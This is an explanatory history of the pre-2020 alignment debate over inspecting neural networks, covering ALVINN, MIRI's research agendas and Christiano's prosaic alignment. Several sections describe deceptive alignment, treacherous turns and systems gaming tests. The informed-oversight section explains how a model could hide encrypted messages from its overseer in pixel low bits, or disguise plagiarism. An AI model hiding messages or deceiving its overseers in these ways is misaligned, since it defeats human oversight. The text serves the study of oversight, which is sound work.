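# The dispute before 2020 over whether deep neural networks could be inspected well enough to align them

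## What it means to inspect a neural network, and why testing was thought insufficient

Inspection, or transparency, means learning what a system will do, or why, from its internal workings and not only from its outputs. Interpretability is the research field that builds tools for inspecting trained neural networks. AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its operators intend, including in situations they did not test it on. Between about 2013 and early 2020, people working on alignment disagreed over whether deep neural networks could ever be inspected well enough for anyone to trust a very capable one. The problem is older than the dispute, and one early case shows much of it on a small scale.

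In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. He drove while a computer recorded the view from a camera and how he turned the wheel, and after a few minutes he let the network take over. The network steered well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel and avoided a crash, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 article reprinted from Nature.

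Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), described training the network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway, after which it drove by itself for about four. He thought even those four miles were somewhat lucky, because that stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. When another car did pass, the vehicle often swerved slightly towards or away from it, depending on how bright the car was against its background. At the bridge, concrete barriers replaced the grass.

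Pomerleau identified the grass as the explanation by looking inside the network and by testing it on pictures. Its average steering error more than doubled on pictures in which a guardrail hid the grass verge.

### What the weights show

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula whose constants come out of a training procedure. Pomerleau's system, ALVINN, had three layers of units, also called neurons. The 960 units of the input layer each held the brightness of one pixel in a coarse picture of the road, on a scale from −1 to +1. Every input unit had a connection to each of four "hidden" units in the middle, and every hidden unit had a connection to each of 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Each connection carries a number, its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each pixel by the weight on its connection, sums the products, adds a constant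 of its own and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1:

$$a_j = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{960} w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that pixel to hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is the constant, and $f$ is the squeezing function. The result, $a_j$, is the hidden unit's activation. The output units repeat the calculation on the four hidden activations, and the vehicle steers in the direction where output activation peaks. Activations change with every picture, but the weights are fixed after training. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counted 3,994 weights in the network, including the constants.

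Training sets the weights. For each picture from the camera, the human driver's steering provides the right answer. A procedure called back-propagation works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. ALVINN was never given a definition of a road, only about a hundred rounds of this training, each on a store of 200 pictures, in roughly four minutes of driving.

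This is why a programmer can print out every weight and still not know what the network has learned. If an ordinary program used the grass, somebody would have written a line telling it to, and somebody else could search for that line. In a network, the grass is a pattern across many weights, none of which means much alone. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American, compares looking for it to asking where in your brain the first digit of your phone number is.

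Pomerleau got round the difficulty by drawing the 960 weights leading into each hidden unit as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. The strong weights were in the upper corners, where the camera saw the roadside, and the centre and bottom of the image had little influence on the network. On the training stretch, the upper left corner had always contained a dark triangle of grass. The triangle was larger the further left the vehicle was, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to turn right, but it was missing at the bridge.

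Pomerleau reported a similar case in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A network drove well in one direction along a dirt road but swerved from side to side in the other. Its hidden units showed that it had formed only weak detectors for the road and was steering mostly by a ditch, which was on the opposite side on the way back.

Pomerleau concluded in the thesis that networks "are not just black boxes", which was a fair claim for ALVINN. But he also acknowledged that weight diagrams soon stop helping. In one network, two of the four hidden units seemed harmful because they suppressed the correct steering output in almost every situation. He understood their purpose only after measuring their effect on an incorrect output, which showed that they suppressed incorrect steering directions. As an experiment, he trained another network on a road with no left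 turns. Its weight diagram looked unremarkable. To expose the fault, he had to vary the road's position and angle and plot the activation of the correct output for each combination. The plot showed that the network suppressed the correct output wherever the road called for a left turn.

That method, which he called sensitivity analysis, depends on knowing which dimensions to vary. Position and angle are obvious choices for a road, but he expected useful dimensions to be harder to find for tasks such as speech recognition. Even for roads, varying only the position would presumably never have revealed the role of the grass, because nobody would have thought to vary the roadside.

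ALVINN is also about as easy to inspect as a neural network can be. It has a single hidden layer, so every weight on the input side belongs to a pixel, and a person can lay the weights out as an image and recognise something. A deep network has many hidden layers, and most of its weights connect one unlabelled unit to another. By 2016 networks had millions of weights, and the largest now have many billions. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) took up Pomerleau's question again in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, which set out to explain the steering of PilotNet, a driving network built by the chip company NVIDIA.

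### Why more testing does not settle it

One might reply that the insides do not matter if the system passes enough tests. For faults that come up often this is right. Rare faults are another matter, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its inputs, and a tester tries $n$ inputs at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small.}$$

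If one input in a billion triggers a fault, a million tests have about a 99.9% chance of missing it. A tester would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of catching it. Meanwhile, a widely used system that handles a billion inputs a day would run into the fault about once a day. That failure rate is tolerable in a spelling corrector but not in a system that can do irreversible damage with one action.

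Testers cannot try every input. Even if each of ALVINN's 960 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{289}$ possible pictures.

The calculation also overstates what testing can show, because it holds only if the tests are drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. A million test pictures from Pomerleau's two training miles would have contained no bridge. A longer training drive might not have fixed the problem either. Pomerleau pointed out that the patch of grass is a good guide to steering over many miles of highway. A network that relies on it makes small errors on nearly every picture and large errors on the few that show a bridge, and its total error can still be lower than if it ignored the grass. Training therefore does least to correct errors on rare inputs, which random tests are also least likely to include.

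His own remedy was to create the rare cases artificially. He altered three out of every four training pictures by adding a patch or recolouring an existing one, mostly towards the upper corners, so that the roadside stopped being a reliable guide. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help. Knowing the fault mattered, because the standard trick of adding random speckle to the pictures made steering worse. The speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. The 21.2-mile run ended when the road changed width, which caused a new kind of failure.

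Testers can do better than random sampling. The machine-learning researcher Dietterich (2016) proposed in a set of slides that an engineer define the bad outcomes and have a search algorithm look for likely paths to them. Such a search can find faults that a million random tests would miss. But it requires someone to define the bad outcomes in advance, and a setting, usually a simulation, in which the system behaves as it would in real use.

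That last condition may fail. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, a 2019 post on the safety of self-driving cars, asks how anyone knows that a vehicle passed its test for the right reason, rather than by luck or by "gaming the test". A car can do the latter without any deception, for instance if the test track has some regularity that ordinary roads lack. A more capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. The formula above then gives no assurance at any value of $n$, because the fault never occurs on a test input. In 2019 alignment researchers called the worst version of this "deceptive alignment", in which a model with other goals behaves well in training because it expects that doing so will serve those goals.

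Inspection appeals to people worried about such cases because it might show what a system would do on inputs that no tester has tried. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on alignment, summarised the common view that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and that being able to see inside gives people more ways to check it.

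### How much inspection is enough

The question "Can we understand this network?" is very vague, and much of the apparent disagreement about it comes from people using different standards for what counts as understanding.

The least demanding standard is explaining one output, such as that the vehicle swerved because the barrier replaced the grass. Even at this level, people can mean different things by success. Dietterich listed several possible measures of a good explanation, including whether the user is satisfied (he put question marks after that one), whether the user knows when not to trust the system, and whether the user can predict what it will do next. An explanation could easily satisfy users without helping them predict the system's behavior.

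A harder standard is finding a fault of a known kind, such as steering by the roadside. The claim covers the network's behaviour in general, but the inspector knows what to look for, and in ALVINN could check the upper corners of the weight diagrams. Success depends on the tool. The missing left turns showed up in a sensitivity analysis but not in a weight diagram.

The most important standard for a system that might deceive its testers is ruling out any hidden goal. The inspector must show that no such goal exists anywhere in the network, in any form, including ones the inspector has never thought of. Finding one bad goal would show that the system fails this standard, but finding none is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. ALVINN was far too simple to have goals to hide, but it offers a rough parallel. Pomerleau had built the network himself, and it had fewer than 4,000 weights.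 He explained the swerve, identified the kind of fault and removed it, but he still did not foresee the trouble with the width of the road.

Some claims that seem to contradict each other do so less clearly once these standards are separated. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, said of neural networks that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, against critics who feared that black-box software would make the logic of critical decisions inscrutable. They could both be right, because Clune was talking about what a network has learned and where it is stored, while Kroll was writing about the governance of software, where it can be enough to establish why a system made a given decision. Baldi wanted scientists to worry less, because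 people trust their own brains without knowing how they work. This argument relies on a track record, which is reasonable where failures are frequent enough to show up in one. Optimists and pessimists about alignment can also make compatible claims, as when one researcher points to a fault that somebody found and another replies that nobody can show there are no more. They do disagree if one of them thinks that finding known kinds of fault is enough to make a powerful system safe.

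Most of the sceptics were at MIRI. Notes of a conversation, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), record that Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted anyone could get a friendly AI out of a powerful engine "built of arbitrary stuff". On the other side, Paul Christiano thought researchers should try to align systems built with existing machine learning, which he called prosaic alignment, and Chris Olah thought people could read networks if they put in enough work. The dispute was about four questions: whether anyone can separate a network's features (the properties of the input that it represents) when the same neurons represent several of them, whether networks use concepts that humans lack, whether inspection can keep up as networks grow, and whether a model could hide what it is doing from its inspectors.

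## Up to 2015: the preference for designs that people can read

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, distrusted neural networks well before they became the main route to capable AI. He gave his reasons in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He pointed out that there is no general method for working out what an arbitrary program computes, but engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer needs only one bridge that she can show will carry 30 tons, not a theory of every possible structure.

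Early hopes for neural networks reminded him of alchemy. Some researchers had expected a layered network trained by back-propagation to be intelligent, without being able to say why. He worried that somebody might eventually build an intelligent AI this way, by combining algorithms that worked, and then believe on equally thin grounds that it was friendly. Faster computers would make this easier, since people with more computing power need less understanding to build an AI. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding at all.

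In the chapter he eventually published, Yudkowsky (2008) also wrote that neural networks are opaque and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque", a weaker claim than that nobody could ever read one. But he feared that the field would accumulate powerful, polished techniques that nobody could use for a friendly AI without redoing three decades of work.

One of his examples resembles Pomerleau's bridge. In a story that Yudkowsky warned might be apocryphal, researchers trained a network to pick out photos of camouflaged tanks for the US Army, and it classified 100 new photos correctly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the photos of empty forest on sunny days.

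Yudkowsky used the story against Bill Hibbard, who had proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building in the result as their goal. Yudkowsky replied that a network trained to recognise smiling faces might count a tiny picture of a smiley as one. In an email exchange, *Two draft papers*, Hibbard objected that this was a trivial failure of primitive networks, not a general problem. He was surely right that a better network could tell a person from a smiley, but Yudkowsky's point still holds, because several rules can fit the same examples, and a good score on those examples does not show which rule the network has learned. This is a reason to inspect the network, and a reason to avoid neural networks only if inspection fails.

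### Why a decision tree seemed safer

Yudkowsky went on to compare neural networks with methods he considered more readable in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), written with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their hypothetical example is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank hides the applicants' race from the algorithm, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When somebody submits ten applications from equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

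If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or came out of simulated evolution, they wrote, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it makes its decisions. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor may be able to discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. It might begin by asking whether the applicant earns more than $50,000 and then, depending on the answer, ask about debts or a former address, until the last branch, called a leaf, gives the decision. To explain a rejection, the auditor follows one path. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables such as income, address and default, with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its "parents", the variables that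 point to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete case:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big)$$

An auditor who suspects that the address affects the result can look up the tables in which it appears. In a neural network, the address would be represented by a pattern across many weights, like the grass in ALVINN.

In this example, a readable tree is only part of what the auditor needs. The ten test applications expose the discrimination. Since race does not appear in the tree, the auditor must already know that race and former address are correlated.

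Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought inspection would matter more for a general AI than for a bank. They drew a comparison with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards a win. A general AI would act in situations that nobody had envisaged, so people could not check its behaviour in every setting and would have to verify what it was trying to do. This was easy for Deep Blue because its programmers had written the search for winning positions themselves, whereas any aim a neural network might have is somewhere in its weights.

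### The price of readability

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, summarised the common view of transparency in a MIRI post in August 2013. On that view, the problem is that many of AI's most useful methods are among the least transparent. He thought reliability should come before capability for safety-critical systems, and above all for a general AI. The common view suggested putting disproportionate effort into transparent methods and into techniques for making opaque methods easier to read.

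For the trade-off he relied largely on Nusser's 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Magdeburg, *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*. Nusser wrote that experts in safety-related fields distrust neural networks, even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can prove that the networks will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Methods that people can interpret, such as decision trees and linear models, usually predict less well.

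Muehlhauser also pointed to a 2003 graph by Schultz and Cronin that plotted a handful of methods, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, by robustness and transparency. The most robust methods tended to be the least transparent. "Robust" here meant flexible and useful on a wide variety of problems, not resistant to unusual inputs. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the graph covered only a tiny sample. He said the trend held more broadly, but he supported this with quotations rather than measurements.

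Nusser's own research suggests that the trade-off is less rigid than the graph implies. At Siemens, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann combined many small models, each using only a few of the inputs, so that an expert could check every one (*Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, 2008). According to a later chapter on this kind of method, *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*, the combination makes up for the single models' weak predictions and is still interpretable. This seems plausible where a few measurements at a time contain most of the information. The method would help much less with pictures. ALVINN's 960 pixels form 460,320 pairs, and hardly any pair reveals much about where the road is.

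The most readable systems in Muehlhauser's survey were logical ones, in which people write the system's knowledge as statements with exact meanings. Some of these allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Engineers had used such proofs for flight control software and pacemakers. But a proof doesn't cover hazards that the writer of the specification failed to anticipate. The method is also expensive. In the CICS project, often cited as a major success for formal techniques, engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

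### Size, labels and tools

One of Muehlhauser's doubts about the common view concerned size. He wrote that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each.

Decision trees raise the same problem. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each decision can have $2^{20}$ leaves, or about a million. Nobody could read the whole tree, but explaining one rejection takes only 20 steps, and a short program could list every path that includes a question about an address. A very large tree therefore keeps much of its advantage for explaining one decision or checking for a suspected fault, but loses most of that advantage when the auditor does not know what to look for, as with a hidden goal.

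The tests in a decision tree also have to mean something to the person reading it. A tree that steered Pomerleau's Humvee might test whether pixel 412 is brighter than some threshold, then test pixel 87, and so on. A person could follow every step without noticing that the tree was steering by the grass. If the pixels were only black or white, one could rewrite ALVINN as a decision tree that gives identical answers, but the tree might need a leaf for every possible picture, and it would not help the driver understand ALVINN any better.

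Muehlhauser similarly conceded in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. The mortgage example looks easy partly because the fields on a bank's application form are already labeled.

He also asked how much of a system's transparency is intrinsic and how much depends on the quality of the interface used to inspect it. When he invited replies to the MIRI post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter answered that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about its behaviour, and a black box if they cannot. On this view, even the best imaginable tool for training neural networks would produce black boxes unless it also supplied a formal model of what the network does. The commenter asked why anyone who had such a model would run the network at all.

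That last step does not follow, because a partial model of a network could establish one safety property without replacing the network. For example, a proof that a car never turns its wheels sharply at high speed cannot drive the car. Pomerleau's experience also counts against the idea that transparency is wholly intrinsic, since he learned far more from ALVINN's weights as a picture than as a list of numbers. Muehlhauser himself mentioned two tools for neural networks. One extracts rules from them, and he called such methods "fairly primitive". The other finds the inputs that most strongly activate a given unit.

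Muehlhauser suggested that people can at least query a Bayesian network for what it "believes" about some X. A commenter objected that this assumes the network has a node for what we mean by X, and that we know which node it is. Another replied that a Bayesian network can answer many questions that have no node of their own, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but somebody still has to know which parts of the network represent A and B.

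Other commenters questioned the value of transparency. One thought it would not help with sufficiently complex systems, and preferred systems whose results are easy to check. Checking that a list is in order, for example, is easier than sorting it. Another argued that reading source code makes reviewers worse at their job, because they trust the programmers' comments and variable names and then skip tests. This commenter wanted two teams to test each other's finished programs without seeing the source.

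The best reply used quicksort, a standard sorting program. Tests on a thousand large random lists would show a running time roughly proportional to $n\log n$ for a list of $n$ items. On rare inputs, however, the time grows as $n^2$, so sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps instead of about 20 million. Random tests would almost certainly miss these inputs, but a person who understood the program could predict the slowdown and construct an input that causes it. But quicksort is short and people wrote it, so the example shows the value of understanding a program and gives little evidence about whether anyone can understand a trained network that way.

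One commenter asked Muehlhauser how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a friendly AI. The question was fair, because putting reliability before capability helps little if someone else builds a capable system first.

### What MIRI's first agenda asked for

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's first technical agenda, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing, together with a gut feeling that the system will go on working, is insufficient when mistakes could be catastrophic. Better tools for viewing a network would not have been enough for them, because they wanted a formal understanding of why the system should behave well. Designers would have to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein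 thought researchers could start on the first straight away, but the second would have to wait until practical designs existed.

Soares and Fallenstein explained the idea with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to draw a tree of every possible continuation, mark the final positions as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move available. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical program approximates when it looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest, so people can use it to judge whether a shortcut is sound. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence, and MIRI went on looking for such foundations for years.

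Their example of a design that nobody could trust in this way came from a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used one to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It met the scoring criterion, but the criterion did not capture what the designers wanted, and the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein noted that the algorithm would not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, so nobody studying such a simulation would have predicted it.

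Back-propagation is less blind than this, but it too keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not anyone knows why. Training left ALVINN relying on the grass because that lowered the error. Pomerleau could explain this afterwards, but he had no theory beforehand of what a network trained on that road would learn.

If a system resists correction, explaining a fault afterwards may be too late. Soares and Fallenstein expected very capable agents to have incentives by default to deceive their programmers, since most goals are easier to achieve if nobody interferes. Punishing an agent for trying to take control would only encourage it to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. They therefore wanted ways of reasoning that never create the incentive to deceive, rather than depending on catching the deception.

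Their standard was very demanding, and the chess analogy supports it less than it seems to. Chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, whereas Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that they did not yet have a full description of the problem a general AI has to solve. They also accepted that in many fields application had come before theory. They wrote that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence for reasons nobody quite grasped, but that it was unlikely anyone could then align them. In making that judgement, they did not consider whether people might come to understand such a system after building it.

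## 2016 and 2017: Christiano's case for aligning ordinary machine learning

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone could align a superintelligence built from poorly understood heuristics, but Paul Christiano thought researchers should try. In November 2016 he argued that the largest share of alignment research should go to what he called prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence). He meant an AI that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

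### The argument for starting early

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

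He then argued that nobody would know how to align such a system. He expected its builders to use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes to get more of it. This suits a game with a score, but Christiano gave the example of an automated company trained to maximise profit, where it could go wrong. A powerful company of this kind might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Its shareholders could benefit as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward, and the law could restrain it as long as it was weak. He knew of no method that would make it represent the shareholders' interests once it was more powerful than its owners and the police.

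People could tightly restrict such systems, but anyone who broke the restrictions would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were powerful enough, a few violators might overtake everyone else. Christiano thought humanity would probably avoid disaster, but that the risk was far too high.

Christiano argued against waiting to work on alignment until researchers could see what advanced AI looks like. Prosaic AGI, by definition, would involve no new ideas about intelligence, so he expected that building it would mostly fill in details. Having the system to study might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but it would not give them an approach if they had none.

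He also put a limit on how much the missing details could matter. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on which of several designs people end up building, and the most likely design has probability $p_{\max}$. An hour spent on that design today has a chance $p_{\max}$ of being useful. An hour spent after the design is settled is certain to go to the right one. Waiting therefore multiplies the expected value of the hour by at most

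$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}$$

which is 2.5 if the favourite has a 40% chance.

A commenter thought the formula should use the least likely design. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, and a design with a 10% probability turns out to be right, nine-tenths of their work is wasted. Christiano explained that he meant the expected value of the first unit of effort, which would go to the most likely design, and agreed that someone unlucky could lose much more. The commenter accepted this for one person but replied that a community would divide its effort among the designs. The difference is small in most cases. With three designs at 60%, 30% and 10%, a proportional split puts 46% of the effort on the right design on average, so knowing the right design in advance would multiply useful effort by about 2.2, compared with 1.7 if all the effort had gone to the most likely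 design.

Christiano's claim that a finished system would teach researchers little seems least convincing for inspection. A researcher can design a training scheme for a network that does not exist yet, but cannot inspect such a network. Pomerleau found out about the grass by examining ALVINN's trained weights.

After the essay reappeared on LessWrong in 2018, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned Christiano's statement that nobody could use reinforcement learning to implement human wishes. Turner argued that rewards change a system's thinking without necessarily making it want reward, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that does what people wish. Christiano agreed that a system trained this way may not be trying to get reward. But he thought that saying rewards have unpredictable effects was very far from knowing which rewards have the right effect, and Turner agreed that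 nobody knew how to choose them. If they are both right, a high score in training is weak evidence of what a system is trying to do, and people need another way to find out.

MIRI objected that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible. Christiano replied that a claim of the form "problem X can't be solved" is very hard to establish, because it covers every solution anyone might ever think of. He compared it to claiming that nobody can break into a computer system. If the problem was impossible, he wanted to know early. Strong evidence of that might persuade AI researchers to take another route or to coordinate on restraint, since they could not expect to catch up on alignment later.

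This is a good argument against confident pessimism, but it gives no reason to expect success. The same logic is a problem for inspection, since the claim that a network has no hidden goals is of the same kind.

### When an overseer cannot judge the output

Christiano hoped to train systems to take actions that a human overseer, given time to think, would approve of. This works only if the overseer can tell which actions deserve approval. He used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving the overseer enough insight into a system's reasoning to judge its actions correctly.

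Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher writing as jessicat (2016), stated the problem formally in *Informed oversight*. A weak system, A, chooses an action $y$. A stronger overseer, B, cares about $U(y)$, which measures how good the action really is. B cannot always work out $U(y)$, so it gives a reward $B(y)$ based on what it can observe. A tries to maximize this reward, and B wants that to be equivalent to maximizing $U(y)$.

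It is the same if $B(y)$ is what Taylor called an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict whether B will pay too much or too little for any action. If $\mathbb{E}_A$ stands for A's expectation, given everything A knows, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\,U(y)-B(y)\,\big]=0 \quad \text{for every action } y.$$

The action that A expects to receive the highest reward is then also the one that A expects to be best. The condition can fail even when B is smarter than A, because A may have had thoughts while choosing $y$ that B never had.

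Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave an example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda. System A produces pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not using them to send messages to a third system, C. Image files commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference between 142 and 143. A can therefore hide a message in the last binary digit of each number. A colour picture with a million pixels has three million of these digits, enough to hide about 375 kilobytes.

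A can encrypt the message with C's public key, which is available to anyone, but only C has the private key needed to decrypt it. The encrypted digits look random to B, and those digits would be random anyway in a picture with no hidden message.

Let $U(y)=1$ for an honest picture and $U(y)=0$ for one with a message. B cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same reward, $b$. A knows which kind it has made. From A's point of view, B's error is $1-b$ on an honest picture and $-b$ on one with a message, and no value of $b$ makes both of these zero. A therefore gains nothing by being honest, even if B is made more intelligent, and it will send messages if it has any other reason to.

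Taylor and colleagues admitted that this example was not very plausible, but their other one is closer to ordinary life. A system trained on human novels is supposed to write an original one, but instead copies an existing book and rewords it enough to defeat a text search. A person comparing the two books would notice the copying at once, but would first have to know which book to compare.

In both cases it is fairly clear what inspection would have to supply. For the novel, the overseer needs the title of the book the system copied, and for the picture, B needs to know whether the last digits came from a random process or a message. Neither requires B to follow the whole computation. Christiano later said that the overseer has to understand what facts the model "knows", which is narrower than fully understanding what the model is doing.

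This is still demanding, because the overseer needs the relevant facts for every action it rewards, without knowing beforehand which facts will be relevant. Seeing all the data that the system sees is not enough. Christiano gave the example of an AI that defends a computer network. An overseer might watch the same traffic and not recognise an attack that the AI had identified.

Taylor considered letting B see A's thought processes as well as the action, so that B could use all of A's information. But B would then need to understand something about A's mental architecture, and she would have preferred a solution that assumed less. For a deep network, gaining that understanding is most of the interpretability problem.

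### Asking the system to explain itself

A could tell B what it knows, which works in some cases. Suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives B only part of its answer. B may be unable to tell whether the part belongs to any complete solution, since B's own solutions mostly look different. But A can show that it does by revealing the rest.

Taylor's tidier version uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. B wants a string of digits that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. B cannot recognise such a string on its own, but if A reveals the input, B can run the function on it and check.

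The problem is much harder if B wants a string that A did *not* produce that way. *Informed oversight* also appeared on Arbital, a wiki that covered alignment, where a commenter pointed out that the hidden message has this form too, since there can be a short proof that a picture is bad but no short proof that it is good. In realistic cases the commenter expected many arguments on both sides, which leaves the question of how to get a system to produce the arguments against its own action. Taylor mentioned making A choose its digits by a provably random procedure, but this would not help with very different problems.

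Christiano suggested training a system to output a report along with each action. The novelist would submit its novel and a list of the works it had borrowed from. Taylor and colleagues wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even when that lowered the action's score. They did not know what form a report should take in general, because a format designed to reveal plagiarism and hidden messages might not be able to record an offence nobody had considered. The commenter on Arbital worried that if the reward depends partly on how informative the report is, and the system also picks the action, it will favour actions that give it plenty to report. A novelist might even copy more books to make its list longer.

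Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes setting the penalty for cheating according to the chance of getting caught. If cheating gains $g$ and the overseer detects it with probability $q$, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when the penalty is larger than $g/q$. An overseer who checks a novel for plagiarism against one book picked at random from a library of ten million would have to set the penalty above ten million times the gain. Saunders had to assume that the system models this arrangement correctly, and that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the concealment. A library catalogue may be such a set for plagiarism, but nobody has an equivalent for everything a capable system might conceal.

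A report is also just another output of the system, so B needs an independent way to check it if the system benefits from hiding something. Inspection is the most direct candidate.

Taylor and colleagues reviewed the tools available in 2016. Some produced pictures of what a neural network represents. Others treated the system as a black box and estimated how much each input affected a particular decision, but it was unclear whether these would work for highly capable systems. A third approach used models simple enough to read in full, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions. Taylor and colleagues called greater transparency "a good first step", but wrote that none of this work dealt with a system that might manipulate its supervisors or get around their checks. Researchers did not yet know what kind of guarantee to ask for.

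### MIRI's second agenda

Informed oversight was one of eight problems in the 2016 agenda. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement in July of that year, the agenda was intended for the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops directly from existing machine learning. MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on it and the other half on the 2014 agenda, which covered the foundations of reliable reasoning. MIRI, the organisation most sceptical of neural networks, was therefore working on how to align them several months before Christiano published his essay, and some of the topics came out of conversations with him.

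The standard was as strict as before. Taylor and colleagues had in mind guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They also rejected any solution that relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

Another of the eight problems was to train systems to detect when their training examples don't determine the right answer. The network that sorted tank photos by the weather, for example, should have requested clarification from its users. One existing method, called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps every hypothesis that has fitted the data so far and gives an answer only when they all agree. If the presence of tanks and the brightness of the photo both fit the labels, the system requests a label from a person for the first photo on which the two hypotheses disagree. The answers it gives are guaranteed to be correct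 only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

In 2017 Taylor, who had led the agenda, announced that she was no longer working on it. Progress had been slow. She and a colleague had developed some concrete ideas about noticing ambiguity, but in retrospect these looked like a dead end. She reported only a slightly better, still vague way of thinking about many of the other problems.

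She thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. Work on the theoretical problems in the 2014 agenda had gone better, partly because it was clearer what would count as a solution. For several of the newer problems, she could not picture what theorem to prove. She came to believe that essential parts of alignment were philosophically hard, so writing current ideas down as mathematics would fail because the ideas were confused.

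This result was discouraging for the method, but only weak evidence about neural networks. Taylor said she preferred theory to experiment. She also said that she had spent much of the period on other work, including mathematics related to the 2014 agenda, and that this made the official story somewhat misleading. Her account mentions no attempt to inspect a trained network. Christiano kept the problem on his list of projects that deserved funding, *AI alignment topics*, where he also asked for "scalable transparency". By this he meant a way of understanding what happens inside sophisticated models that would help prevent a treacherous turn (a system behaving well until it is strong enough not to) and would predictably carry over to very powerful models.

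### What Christiano and MIRI disagreed about

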